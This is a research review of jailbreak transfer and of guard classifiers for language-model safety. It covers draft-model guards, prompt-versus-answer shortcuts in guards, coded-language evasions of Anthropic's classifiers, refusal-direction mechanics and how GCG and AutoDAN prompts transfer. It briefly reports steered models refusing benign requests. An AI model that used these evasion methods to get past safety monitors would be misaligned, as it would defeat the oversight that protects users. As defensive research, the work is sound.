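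A larger difference is that Mishra and colleagues' classifiers read the answer whose harmfulness they had to predict, whereas a draft-model guard reads a different model's answer. All seven models in their corpus answered the same prompts, so one could use it to test how much this matters. For example, one could give a guard the smallest Llama model's answers and measure how well it predicts harmful answers from the largest Gemma. Mishra and colleagues report no such test. Each guard's score would probably fall between its scores in the two columns, but it is hard to guess where.

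### How much of the answer a guard needs

Mishra and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned classifiers on only the first 10%, 20% and so on of each answer. With 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-answer scores. Llama Guard scored about 0.78 with 30% of the answer and 0.885 with all of it. The other four classifiers got most of their gain from the first 10%. All of them were trained only on complete answers, so classifiers built for partial answers could do better.

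If the same held for drafts, a provider could stop each one early and save much of the compute needed to write it. Cai and colleagues suggest this as future work, but the result may not carry over to their draft models. The seven models in the corpus often start by apologising or agreeing to help, which shows how they will respond. OPT-125M wasn't trained to do either, so a harmful phrase could turn up anywhere in its rambling, including after the point where the provider stopped it.

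### Is the guard judging the draft or the prompt?

The guard is supposed to assess only the draft, but its input also includes the prompt, which may influence the verdict. In the extreme case, the guard would label as unsafe any text that followed a harmful prompt, and the 20 votes would give no more information than classifying the prompt once.

OPT-125M's remark about "the largest bot ever" describes how often a bot would try to kill the writer. On its own, the remark is odd rather than dangerous, but it seems much more sinister after a prompt about automating hate speech.

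Two findings from Cai and colleagues show that the guard's labels don't depend on the prompt alone. If they did, all 20 drafts for a prompt would get the same label and every unsafe-draft ratio would be 0 or 1, but many ratios were in between. The same attack prompts also produced many more unsafe labels with some draft models than with others, even though the guard was the same.

A milder version of the problem is consistent with both findings. The guard might label any draft answering a harmful prompt unsafe unless the draft clearly refuses or changes the subject. A draft model that never refuses would then appear easy to jailbreak, even if its drafts were harmless. The labels would vary from draft to draft, but they would be weak evidence of whether the drafts contained anything harmful.

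Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, measured how much the prompt sways a guard. Their benchmark covers English and seven languages of Southeast Asia. They had Llama Guard 3 judge the same answers with the prompt and without it:

| Prompt and answer | Error in judging the answer, after recognising the prompt as harmful | Prompt visible | Prompt hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
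| Harmful prompt, safe answer | Guard labels the answer harmful | 4% | 1% |
| Harmful prompt, harmful answer | Guard labels the answer safe | 16% | 26% |

Tasawong and colleagues conclude that harmful prompts encourage the guard to take a shortcut and judge the prompt instead of the answer. The effect was small for safe answers to these prompts. The guard got 4% of them wrong, while a guard that ignored the answer would have got nearly all of them wrong. The prompt also helped the guard catch more of the harmful answers, although some of those extra catches may have come from the same shortcut. The shortcut could cause more errors on drafts from a very small model, because a muddled paragraph on a forbidden topic doesn't show that the answer is safe as well as a clear refusal or a careful explanation does.

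On the same benchmark, Llama Guard 3 misclassified more than 99% of the pairs with a safe prompt and a harmful answer, often by labelling both parts safe. If the guard accepts any answer to an innocent-looking prompt as safe, disguising a harmful prompt well could get both the prompt and the draft past it. However, the figure probably depends heavily on how Tasawong and colleagues handled borderline material, such as criticism of the Thai royal family. They counted a merely "sensitive" prompt as safe and a sensitive answer as harmful, so a pair in which both parts were borderline would fall into this group.

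A guard can appear to judge answers when it has only learned which topics tend to go with unsafe ones. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) turned texts into numerical vectors and scored each one by whether it was closer to the average safe example or the average unsafe one. In two datasets, scores based on the prompts alone predicted the answers' labels with a ROC-AUC of 0.68 to 0.83. ROC-AUC is the probability that the score ranks a random safe item and a random unsafe item in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. When Kadadekar restricted the test to prompts that had both safe and unsafe answers, the ROC-AUC dropped to between 0.50 and 0.55.

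The comparison by Cai and colleagues has the same weakness as Kadadekar's, although Kadadekar tested simple vector scores rather than guard models like Llama Guard. Cai and colleagues' attack prompts ask for things like bombs and ransomware, while their benign prompts are everyday tasks, so a guard could separate the two groups by topic without learning anything from the drafts. Llama Guard 2 missed many of the attacks when it saw only the prompts, so topic alone was not enough for it to catch them. But it could be stricter about the same topic when its instructions ask it to judge an answer.

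### A test with the wrong drafts

Replacing the drafts would show whether the guard's unsafe labels depend on the drafts or only on the prompts. The guard, the attack prompts and the voting rule would stay the same, but each prompt would come with an unrelated draft, such as a recipe written in reply to a cooking question. If the guard still labelled as many drafts unsafe, the prompts would explain the labels. If nearly all of the unsafe labels disappeared, the real drafts must have contributed to those labels. A second version could use a stock refusal, to test whether the guard labels a draft unsafe merely because it does not refuse.

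An empty draft could be a misleading control, even though it seems like the simplest one. When Mishra and colleagues withheld the answer from their fine-tuned Llama Guard and left its threshold unchanged, it flagged almost every pair, including those with benign prompts. It was reacting to the missing answer rather than to a harmful request. An unrelated draft at least keeps the input in the guard's usual format.

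None of the studies cited here ran this test on a draft-model guard. It would take little work, because Cai and colleagues already have 4.23 million answers from small models and would only need to shuffle some of them and label them again. If unrelated drafts worked as well as real ones, a provider could drop the draft model and attach the same stock paragraph to every prompt. It would also mean that transfer between models plays no part in the guard's success.

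The closest experiment adds text to an answer instead of replacing it. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) put a single sentence in front of each of 282 harmful answers from WildGuard's test set. They tried three refusals, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", and three sentences that were not refusals, such as a statement that Paris is the capital of France. At least one of the refusals changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of the answers, compared with 0.7% for the other sentences. The refusals changed the verdict of the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 for 6.4% of the answers.

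WildGuard probably learned this from its training data, which contained 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. Two guards trained on a wider variety of safe answers changed their verdicts for only about 5% of the answers, not much more than with the control sentences.

The prompts never changed in this experiment, so the guards were clearly using the answers. But WildGuard's classifications depended on whether the answer contained a refusal, as one would expect if it treated a harmful prompt without a refusal as unsafe. Feng and colleagues did not test what a guard does when the harmful text is removed and only an unrelated answer remains.

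The same weakness could lead the guard to label a draft safe because it opens with an apology, even though it then complies. Cai and colleagues' rule that refusals count as a sign of harm would help if the check for refusals detects the apology.

### Why Anthropic's classifier reads both together

Hiding the prompt from the guard would stop the prompt from influencing the label, but Anthropic's experience suggests that the guard would then be unable to recognise some harmful answers. The company's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another that saw only answers. The system raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

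Attackers found they could get past the second classifier by having the model answer in coded language. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the prompt is a riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The answer describes how to collect "sun's fire" in a glass vessel and slowly combine it with "sea's gift". By itself the answer reads like fantasy, but the clues in the prompt show that it is a method for making hydrochloric acid.

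Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt, then reads the answer in small batches as the model writes it, each time together with the prompt. People in a bounty programme attacked both systems, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

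The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older system and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate per query. The exchange classifier also refused less real traffic (0.038% compared with 0.073%) but needed 50% more computing power.

With so few vulnerabilities, the difference in rates could be luck. If both systems were equally strong and every query had the same small chance of success, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also read the answers with a larger model than the older system used, which may account for some of the improvement. Results from two later versions that also read prompt and answer together make the finding more convincing. Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to one version, and a single high-risk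 vulnerability in about 198,000 queries to the other.

The later versions also needed less computing power. The last of them first applies a linear probe, a weighted sum of the target model's internal activations that takes almost no computation. Only the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe flags goes to a separate classifier. This system added 3.5% as much computation as the older pair did, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. Because it reads the target model's answers, it would have had the reassembled forbidden question or the riddle's solution to check, but it can catch such an attack only after the target model has started to answer.

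## Why jailbreak prompts transfer between models

A draft-model guard never sees the target model's answer, so it relies on a small draft model failing on the same prompts as the larger target. Researchers still disagree about why separately trained models share weaknesses. The explanation affects which draft model a provider should choose, such as one closely related to the target or one never trained to refuse.

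### From image classifiers to language models

Transfer first puzzled researchers in image recognition. A small, computed change to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and other classifiers often mislabel the same altered picture. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) lists several explanations from that period. One is that different classifiers learn the same fragile patterns from their training images. Others involve the models' complexity or how similar their gradients are.

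In 2023, Zou and colleagues' GCG strings carried over from open language models to commercial ones. In 2024, two groups optimised images to jailbreak vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, and found that the images hardly worked on other vision-language models, though many people had expected them to transfer. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this failure in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, and any good account of transfer has to cover it as well as the successes.

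### Similar models, similar weaknesses

One explanation is that models learn similar internal representations of text, so a prompt that jailbreaks one model can jailbreak another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 jailbreak strategies into 10,329 prompts and collected ten answers per prompt from every model, about two million in all. Another language model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

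A prompt's jailbreak strength on a model is the average score of the model's ten answers, and its jailbreak success is the highest of those scores. If two answers score 0.9 and the other eight score 0, the strength is 0.18 and the success is 0.9. Strength is similar to the unsafe-draft ratio, but the ratio uses yes-or-no labels instead of scores.

To compare two models' representations, Angell and colleagues ran 10,000 harmless prompts through both and recorded each model's internal activations at the end of every prompt. For each prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. The similarity of the two models is

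$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbour links that both models have}}{\text{neighbour links that at least one model has}}$$

With three neighbours instead of 100, one model's nearest prompts to a question about boiling an egg might be about poaching an egg, making an omelette and cooking rice. Another model's might be about poaching an egg, making an omelette and boiling potatoes. The models share two of the four distinct neighbours, so their similarity for this prompt is 0.5. With lists of 100, a similarity of 0.5 means the models share about 67 neighbours per prompt. Two random lists would share about one. Few pairs of models in the study scored above 0.5.

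Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They measured this with ROC-AUC and averaged the two directions for each pair of models. No pair with highly similar representations showed weak transfer. Transfer varied a lot among less similar pairs, and some of them transferred well. Transfer followed similarity much more closely among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large. These six form only 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

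These results are least informative about the pairs a draft-model guard would use, a tiny draft model and a large target. The smallest model in the study has four times as many parameters as OPT-125M. A tiny model and a large one probably have fairly dissimilar representations, and similarity predicted little for dissimilar pairs. A guard also only needs an attack's strength on the small model to predict its success on the large one, and an average over both directions could hide a weak result in that direction. Finally, ROC-AUC measures ranking, so an attack could be among the strongest on both models and still produce too few unsafe drafts to pass the guard's threshold.

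Models from one family tend to share training data and, presumably, methods of safety training, so something else they have in common might explain both their similar representations and the transfer of jailbreaks between them. Angell and colleagues addressed this by changing the similarity directly. They trained a model from one family to imitate a model from another, using only the second model's answers to harmless prompts. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per hundred to 59. In all three pairs, prompts that were strong on the imitator then succeeded more often on the model it imitated.

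This is good evidence that similarity plays some causal role, since the imitator learned nothing about how the other model handles harmful requests. It is not conclusive, because the extra training may also have changed how readily the imitator refuses. If the imitator became stricter, only the most powerful prompts would remain in the "strong" group, and those would do better on any model. Transfer and similarity also did not rise and level off together. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

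Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, found a related pattern using only models' answers. They mapped 79 models by how similarly the models answered a set of prompts, then predicted each model's overall jailbreak rate from its neighbours' rates. Answers to harmless prompts predicted these rates about as well as answers to a typical category of harmful prompts. But two models could each fail on 30% of attacks without sharing any, and a guard that relies on drafts needs them to fail on the same attacks.

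### Same training data, different weaknesses

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that models trained on exactly the same text still differ in more than a few of their weaknesses. If models share weaknesses because they learn from much the same text, these models should share nearly all of them. Chang and colleagues started with one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained on 25 different collections of text, three times per collection. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. The resulting 150 models each answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

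For every pair of models, they calculated how closely the rates of non-refusal agreed from prompt to prompt, after correcting for sampling noise:

| What the two models share, besides the kind of safety training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same original training run | 0.984 |
| The same training text, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Separate runs on the same text differ mainly in chance details, such as the random starting values and the order of the data, which mattered about five times as much as the choice of text. Repeating a run from the same random seed did not restore the agreement either. The correlation was 0.844, much closer to that of separate runs. Chang and colleagues got similar results with 150-million-parameter models, roughly the size of the draft models that Cai and colleagues used.

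The study measures refusals rather than harm, and its automatic judge missed many refusals. An audit lowered the measured average rate of non-refusal from 53% to 28%. But when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand, models from the same run still agreed more closely than models from separate runs.

Part of the 0.779 correlation between otherwise unrelated models arises because some attacks are stronger than others on any model, and some requests are easier to get answered. Chang and colleagues could separate these effects for 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 91 attack templates with 300 requests. After they subtracted each template's general strength and each request's general difficulty, the gap in correlation between same-run pairs and separate-run pairs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of what unrelated models share is therefore a common ranking of attacks and requests.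 The top of that ranking still varies, and only 27% of pairs of models from separate runs of the same text had the same best template.

These findings fit the shared-representation account reasonably well, because two models from one training run start with identical internals. They fit less well with the idea that the training text alone determines a model's weak points. A draft model and its target come from different training runs, and they usually have different data, safety training and very different sizes. The draft model is therefore more likely to react to attacks that work on nearly every model than to one that exploits a peculiarity of the target.

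### The refusal direction

Similar representations might explain why two models process a prompt similarly, but not how the prompt stops them from refusing. Research on the internal mechanism of refusal explains this more specifically.

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted:

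$$r = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, $r$, is a candidate refusal direction. It points from the model's average activation on harmless instructions to its average activation on harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues calculated many candidates at different layers and token positions, and kept the one that controlled refusal best.

Erasing this direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The method worked on models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. A single direction may be too simple a description, since Chang and colleagues cite later studies that found several dimensions involved, or a refusal signal separate from the model's recognition of harm. But the interventions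 show that this direction strongly influences refusal.

Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction to study which GCG strings transfer. They took 100 harmful requests and optimised 100 strings for each one, on each of four chat models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. They then tried every string on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. For each combination, they measured how far the string moved the model away from refusal:

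$$\text{push} = a_{\text{request}} \cdot r \;-\; a_{\text{request + string}} \cdot r$$

If a request scores 10 along the refusal direction alone and 3 with the string added, the push is the difference, 7. Ball and colleagues also measured how strongly each request alone activated the refusal direction, how far the string moved the activations in other directions, and how similar the two requests were in meaning.

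Push was the most consistent predictor of a successful jailbreak. With the other internal measures held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 for Llama 3.2 and about 37 for Llama 2. Requests that already activated the refusal direction strongly were harder to jailbreak on three of the models, and for Vicuna this mattered more than push. Similarity of meaning between requests explained less than 5% of the variation on every model, so a string made for a request about bombs was not much more likely to work on another request about weapons than on one about fraud.

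Some of the link between a string's push away from refusal and its transfer is causal. When Ball and colleagues made GCG favour strings with a larger push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% of combinations. When they gave push too much weight, the rate fell to about 1%, so a string must do more than move the model away from refusal.

Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on one model. Ball and colleagues examined transfer between models for only one pair, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (3 billion). Strings made on Llama, which they describe as the more aligned model, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's strings did on Llama. Push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen. In the other direction, too few strings worked for any measure to be significant.

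*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, reaches a similar conclusion from different models. It took attacks developed on models such as Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-v3 and tested them on three others, and it warns that attacks on advanced models put models with weaker safeguards at greater risk. The most transferable attack succeeded only about 43% of the time on average.

A draft-model guard needs jailbreaks to transfer in this direction, from a well-defended target to a poorly defended draft model. But the asymmetry may have little to do with what the models share. Qwen was also vulnerable to many of the strings made on Qwen itself, while most of the strings made on Llama failed on Llama, so Qwen may simply be easier to break with any string. The better-defended model in this pair was the smaller one, so the result concerns strength of safety training rather than size.

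The refusal account is also difficult to apply to the draft models that Cai and colleagues chose. An attack can push a model away from refusing only if the model would otherwise refuse, and OPT-125M has had no safety training. Researchers have not settled whether a refusal direction exists before such training, and even if it does, it is unlikely to make OPT-125M refuse.

### Attacks on text and attacks on internals

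Gupta and colleagues noticed that every clear case of transfer involved an attack on the input that models share, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt. They proposed that attacks on a model's internal representations do not transfer unless the two models' representations line up.

For example, suppose two networks each turn an input into a pair of numbers, then turn that pair into an output. The first stores the pair as $(a, b)$ and outputs the first number, while the second stores it as $(b, a)$ and outputs the second number. Both output $a$, so they behave identically. An attacker who changes the input to raise $a$ raises both outputs by the same amount, but adding 1 to the first stored number in each network raises only the first network's output.

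Gupta and colleagues proved the same for larger networks whose internals differ by any reversible linear transformation. If the transformation is a random rotation in 1,000 dimensions, the best internal attack on one network has on average about 2.5% as much effect on the other, and that effect is as likely to help as to harm.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the images also fooled classifiers that had not been used to create the attack, while changes to the internal activations mostly did not. For language models, they optimised a "soft prompt", a sequence of numbers fed directly into the model in place of words. It jailbroke the model they had optimised it on but hardly affected independently trained ones. It did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model given different amounts and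 kinds of further training. The activations of these versions still pointed in almost the same directions.

This would also explain the failed image jailbreaks. In these vision-language models, a separate component, different in each model, converts a picture into activations for the language model. The picture therefore acts more like a change to the model's internals than like text. When Gupta and colleagues instead optimised strings of text on two such models at a time and tried them on 14 others, some strings worked every time on some models and never on others. Transfer seemed stronger between models with the same underlying language model, as the results of Chang and colleagues would lead us to expect.

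The shared-representation account still holds, but in a narrower form, in which similar models share the arrangement of prompts relative to one another but not the numbers that encode it. In the two-number example, swapping the numbers leaves the distances between inputs unchanged. Every prompt would have the same neighbours in both networks, and the similarity measure of Angell and colleagues would give a perfect 1, even though an internal attack on one network has no effect on the other.

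Transfer of text prompts also doesn't prove that two models have even this much in common. If the second network multiplied one of its internal numbers by a hundred and corrected for it at the output, many nearest neighbours would change, but every attack on the input would still transfer. Angell and colleagues did find some pairs of models with low similarity and strong transfer, so similarity may be sufficient for transfer without being necessary.

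The distinction is mildly encouraging for the guard. Users of a commercial service can normally send only text or files, and the guard passes their text to the draft model unchanged, so the guard faces the kind of attack that can transfer. A provider that accepts pictures has more reason to worry.

### Different attacks may work for different reasons

In the accounts so far, researchers look for one mechanism behind transfer. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested whether there is one in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025). They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods, including role play, odd spellings and instructions to open with a particular phrase, and tried them on five open models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations at the end of the prompt whether the jailbreak will succeed.

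When the training data included the attack methods used in testing, the probes predicted jailbreak success with at least 70% accuracy on every model and more than 80% on three. When Kirch and colleagues left one method out of training and tested the probe on it, average accuracy was typically under 70% and often worse than random guessing. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

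A probe could also fail because it learned the style of the attacks it was trained on instead of what makes them work, so the result doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. Still, it is a reason for caution in extending the findings of Ball and colleagues, who studied only GCG strings, to AutoDAN's readable stories or PAIR's rewritten requests. How well a jailbreak transfers may depend on how it works. An attack that suppresses refusal might transfer to any model that learned to refuse in a similar way, while one that hides the request in code transfers only to models that can decode it.

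The probes did better on unfamiliar attacks in one of the five models, an eight-billion-parameter model from Mistral that Kirch and colleagues describe as having no safety training. Perhaps, because this model refuses few requests, an attack's success depends more on the request than on the jailbreak technique.

### Gaps in safety training

An older explanation is that jailbreak prompts transfer because of safety training rather than representations. *Jailbroken* (2023) describes two ways this training fails. In the first, called competing objectives, developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker writes a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For example, the attacker may tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction looks harmless, but a model that follows it has already started to agree to the request.

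The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from far fewer examples, so it may understand a request in an unusual form that its safety training never covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the same argument about newer training methods, and suggests that a combination of attacks can get past a model that resists each one separately.

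On this view, prompts transfer because developers train their models in similar ways and leave similar gaps. Angell and colleagues argue that this explanation is incomplete, since imitating a model's harmless answers was enough to increase transfer. The results of Chang and colleagues also count against a simple version, in which the safety data determine the gaps. Their models all had the same safety training, yet those from separate runs had noticeably different weaknesses. One could reply that how far safety training generalises depends on what the model has already learned. That is plausible, but it makes the two accounts similar, because what a model has already learned is more or less what its representations encode.

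The accounts differ most in their predictions for small models. Mismatched generalisation requires a model to have capabilities that its safety training does not cover. Attacks that rely on this, such as translated requests, should transfer poorly to small models that cannot understand them, even if those models are bad at refusing. Competing objectives should also matter less for a model like OPT-125M, because nobody trained it to follow instructions.

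### A draft model may need no jailbreak

Unsafe drafts also have a simpler explanation that requires no shared weakness. A small draft model with little or no safety training may answer a harmful request with or without an attack. The string that GCG adds to jailbreak the target model would then only add odd text to the draft model's prompt. Both models produce harmful answers, so the prompt meets the formal definition of transfer, but the attack has jailbroken only the target.

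Many small models do answer such requests. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 of them, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, on 70 harmful questions and 12 ways of asking them. When asked plainly, 22 of the 59 models (37.3%) gave harmful answers more than half the time. They included only models trained to follow instructions, and left out base models, such as OPT-125M, partly because of their higher safety risks.

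However, small size alone does not make a model answer harmful questions. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) reports that small models from the Llama, Phi, MiniCPM and Qwen series gave harmful answers to about 10% or fewer of plain harmful questions. TinyLlama-1.1B gave harmful answers much more often than Llama-3.2-1B, which is almost the same size. Wang and colleagues likewise found that training details mattered more than the number of parameters. This account should therefore apply to OPT-125M, and probably to SmolLM-135M, but much less to a small Llama or Qwen.

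Several results from Cai and colleagues fit this explanation. Their six small models included Llama-3.2-1B, from the same family as the target Llama-3-70B, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, from the same family as the target Qwen1.5-72B. If similar representations were the main cause, these two should have been the best draft models for their own families. Instead, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, which are related to none of the targets, were among the most vulnerable.

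Cai and colleagues also measured transfer to the small models as GCG attacks were optimised. It stayed high throughout, with no consistent rise or fall. This suggests that the optimised string was not what broke the small models, since otherwise we would expect early strings to work less well. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the transfer rate counts only prompts that also get an unsafe answer from the large model, and the early prompts that did so may have needed little help from a string. For some pairs of models, AutoDAN's prompts did transfer better with more optimisation steps, but AutoDAN rewrites the text around the request, which could make the prompt easier for an untrained model to continue.

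Prompts about violence often drew unsafe drafts from OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M when the attacker had made them for Llama-3-70B or Phi-3-medium, but seldom when the target was Qwen1.5-72B. This is harder to explain, because an untrained model should respond to the request whichever large model the attacker targeted. The way Cai and colleagues calculate transfer could again be responsible, since the rate would also be low if Qwen1.5-72B itself had resisted those prompts.

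The untrained-draft explanation seems the most likely for OPT-125M because it assumes only that a model without refusal training will not refuse. The other explanations may matter more for draft models with real safety training, and for attacks that disguise the request so heavily that the draft model must interpret it the same way the target does.

### Telling the explanations apart

The simplest experiment is to give the draft model each harmful request twice, once plainly and once with the attack. If 60% of drafts were unsafe for the plain requests and 65% for the attacks, the attacks would account for only five percentage points, and calling the rest transfer would be misleading. With figures of 5% and 65%, the attacks would account for nearly all the unsafe drafts. A third version, with random text of the same length in place of the optimised string, would show whether the particular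 string matters or any distraction would have the same effect.

One could also train OPT-125M to refuse plain harmful requests and then repeat the attacks. If it still produced harmful text, the attacks would be overcoming its refusal training, which is transfer in the full sense. If it refused nearly everything, its earlier unsafe drafts must have come from a lack of refusal training. This test should count harmful text and refusals separately, because the guard's usual ratio combines them.

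Separating the effects of shared representations from those of gaps in safety training requires models that share one but not the other. If two versions of the same base model, trained on different safety data, fail on the same prompts, shared representations are probably responsible. If two different base models trained on the same safety data agree more closely than those two versions do, gaps in that data are the better explanation. Chang and colleagues already have suitable models, because they gave three of their base models a second kind of safety training to check that their main result would hold. It did, but they compared models within each kind of safety training, and this test requires comparing them between the two kinds.

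If a shared refusal mechanism explains transfer, a string that pushes the target model strongly away from refusal should do the same to a safety-trained draft model, and the strings that push both should be the ones that transfer. If strings that don't push the draft model away from refusal transferred equally well, something else would have to explain their transfer.

The results would affect which draft model a provider should choose. If shared representations matter most, the provider should choose a small model related to the target and might have to replace it whenever the target changes. If a lack of safety training matters most, the same draft model could serve many targets, and the provider should choose one that interprets disguised requests well but hasn't been trained to refuse them. OPT-125M hasn't been trained to refuse such requests, but it doesn't interpret them well.

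## How often prompts that break a large model produce unsafe drafts

A draft-model guard is useful only if jailbreaks often transfer from the large model to the draft model. Cai and colleagues measured how often this happens using the roughly 30,000 jailbreak prompts they had generated against Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Phi-3-medium. The large models answered each prompt once, six small models answered the same prompts between 1 and 35 times, and Llama Guard 2 labelled all the answers.

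### Rates by attack and draft model

The main comparison uses the final prompt that an attack produced for each of the 50 harmful requests, with one draft per prompt. For GCG prompts, the transfer rate reached 0.88. The rates were highest when OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M answered prompts made for Llama-3-70B and Phi-3-medium. For AutoDAN prompts, the rates peaked at 0.53 and were mostly below 0.2. AutoDAN prompts made for Phi-3-medium hardly transferred. Cai and colleagues also generated prompts with PAIR but left them out of this comparison.

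Each rate is based on only about 50 prompts, so an observed rate of 0.88 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.76 to 0.94, and an observed rate of 0.2 with one from 0.11 to 0.33. The gap between the best GCG rates and most AutoDAN rates is much too large to be chance, but chance could easily explain a difference of 0.1 between two draft models.

Some differences between draft models were larger than that. Qwen2.5-0.5B had moderate rates of unsafe drafts with GCG prompts, while SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-360M had much lower rates than SmolLM-135M. Size cannot explain the drop from SmolLM-135M to its successor, SmolLM2-135M, because both have the same number of parameters.

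The drop is also hard to explain if a weakly trained draft model simply answers harmful requests, with or without an attack. When Wang and colleagues put plainly worded harmful questions to the chat versions of both models, SmolLM-135M gave harmful answers to 48.6% and SmolLM2-135M to 47.1%. If only the tendency to answer such questions mattered, the two should be about equally good draft models. GCG's odd strings may disrupt the newer model more, but the gap was modest when Wang and colleagues optimised the strings on each model directly, with success rates of 40.0% for SmolLM-135M and 31.4% for SmolLM2-135M.

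Rates also varied by type of harm. With the four more responsive draft models, they often exceeded 0.6 for hacking, violence, theft and misinformation, and were generally lower for cyberbullying, drugs and fraud. Only two of the 50 requests were about drugs and three about theft, so a single request can change the result for categories this small. For violence, the rates of OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M were 0.70 to 0.90 when the target was Llama-3-70B or Phi-3-medium, but often below 0.20 when it was Qwen1.5-72B.

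More optimisation did not consistently change GCG's rates. AutoDAN's rates tended to rise with more optimisation for prompts aimed at Llama-3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B, but stayed low for prompts aimed at Phi-3-medium. Cai and colleagues conclude that further AutoDAN steps increase transfer, but their formula is also consistent with a different explanation.

### What the formula counts

For $n$ prompts with $b$ drafts each, the formula for the transfer rate amounts to

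$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} L_p \cdot \ell_{p,i}\right)$$

$L_p$ is 1 if the large model's answer to prompt $p$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and $\ell_{p,i}$ is defined the same way for draft $i$. Their product is 1 only when both the answer and the draft are unsafe. A prompt that the large model answers safely therefore adds nothing to the rate but still counts in $n$.

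In an appendix, Cai and colleagues describe the rate differently, as the proportion of jailbreaks that succeed on the small model given that they succeeded on the large one. To get that number, one would have to divide by the prompts that broke the large model instead of by all prompts. The two are related by

$$\text{transfer rate} = (\text{share of prompts that break the large model}) \times (\text{share of their drafts that are unsafe})$$

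If 40% of prompts break the large model and 80% of the drafts for those prompts are unsafe, the formula gives 0.32. A reader who takes the appendix's description at face value would think that only a third of successful attacks transfer, when four fifths do. A different attack could produce the same 0.32 with the percentages swapped:

| For 100 prompts with one draft each | Weak attack, strong transfer | Strong attack, weak transfer |
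|---|---|---|
| Prompts that break the large model | 40 | 80 |
| Share of those with an unsafe draft | 80% | 40% |
| Transfer rate by the formula | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Successful attacks with a safe draft | 8 | 48 |

A provider would care most about the last row, because those attacks work on the target model and leave no trace in the draft.

Cai and colleagues infer from AutoDAN's low transfer rates that it tailors its prompts to the model under attack, but the near-zero rates for Phi-3-medium could also mean that AutoDAN seldom broke that model. Similarly, if additional AutoDAN steps make an attack more successful on the large model, the transfer rate given by the formula rises even if the small models respond as before.

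Comparisons between draft models are more reliable. When several small models answer the same prompts, the share of prompts that break the large model is the same for all of them, so it cannot explain differences in their rates. The highest rate also limits how often the other models could have written unsafe drafts for the prompts that broke the large model. Suppose one draft model has a rate of 0.53 and another has 0.2 on the same prompts. At least 53% of the prompts must have broken the large model, so the second model wrote unsafe drafts for at most 0.2/0.53, or 38%, of the prompts that broke it.

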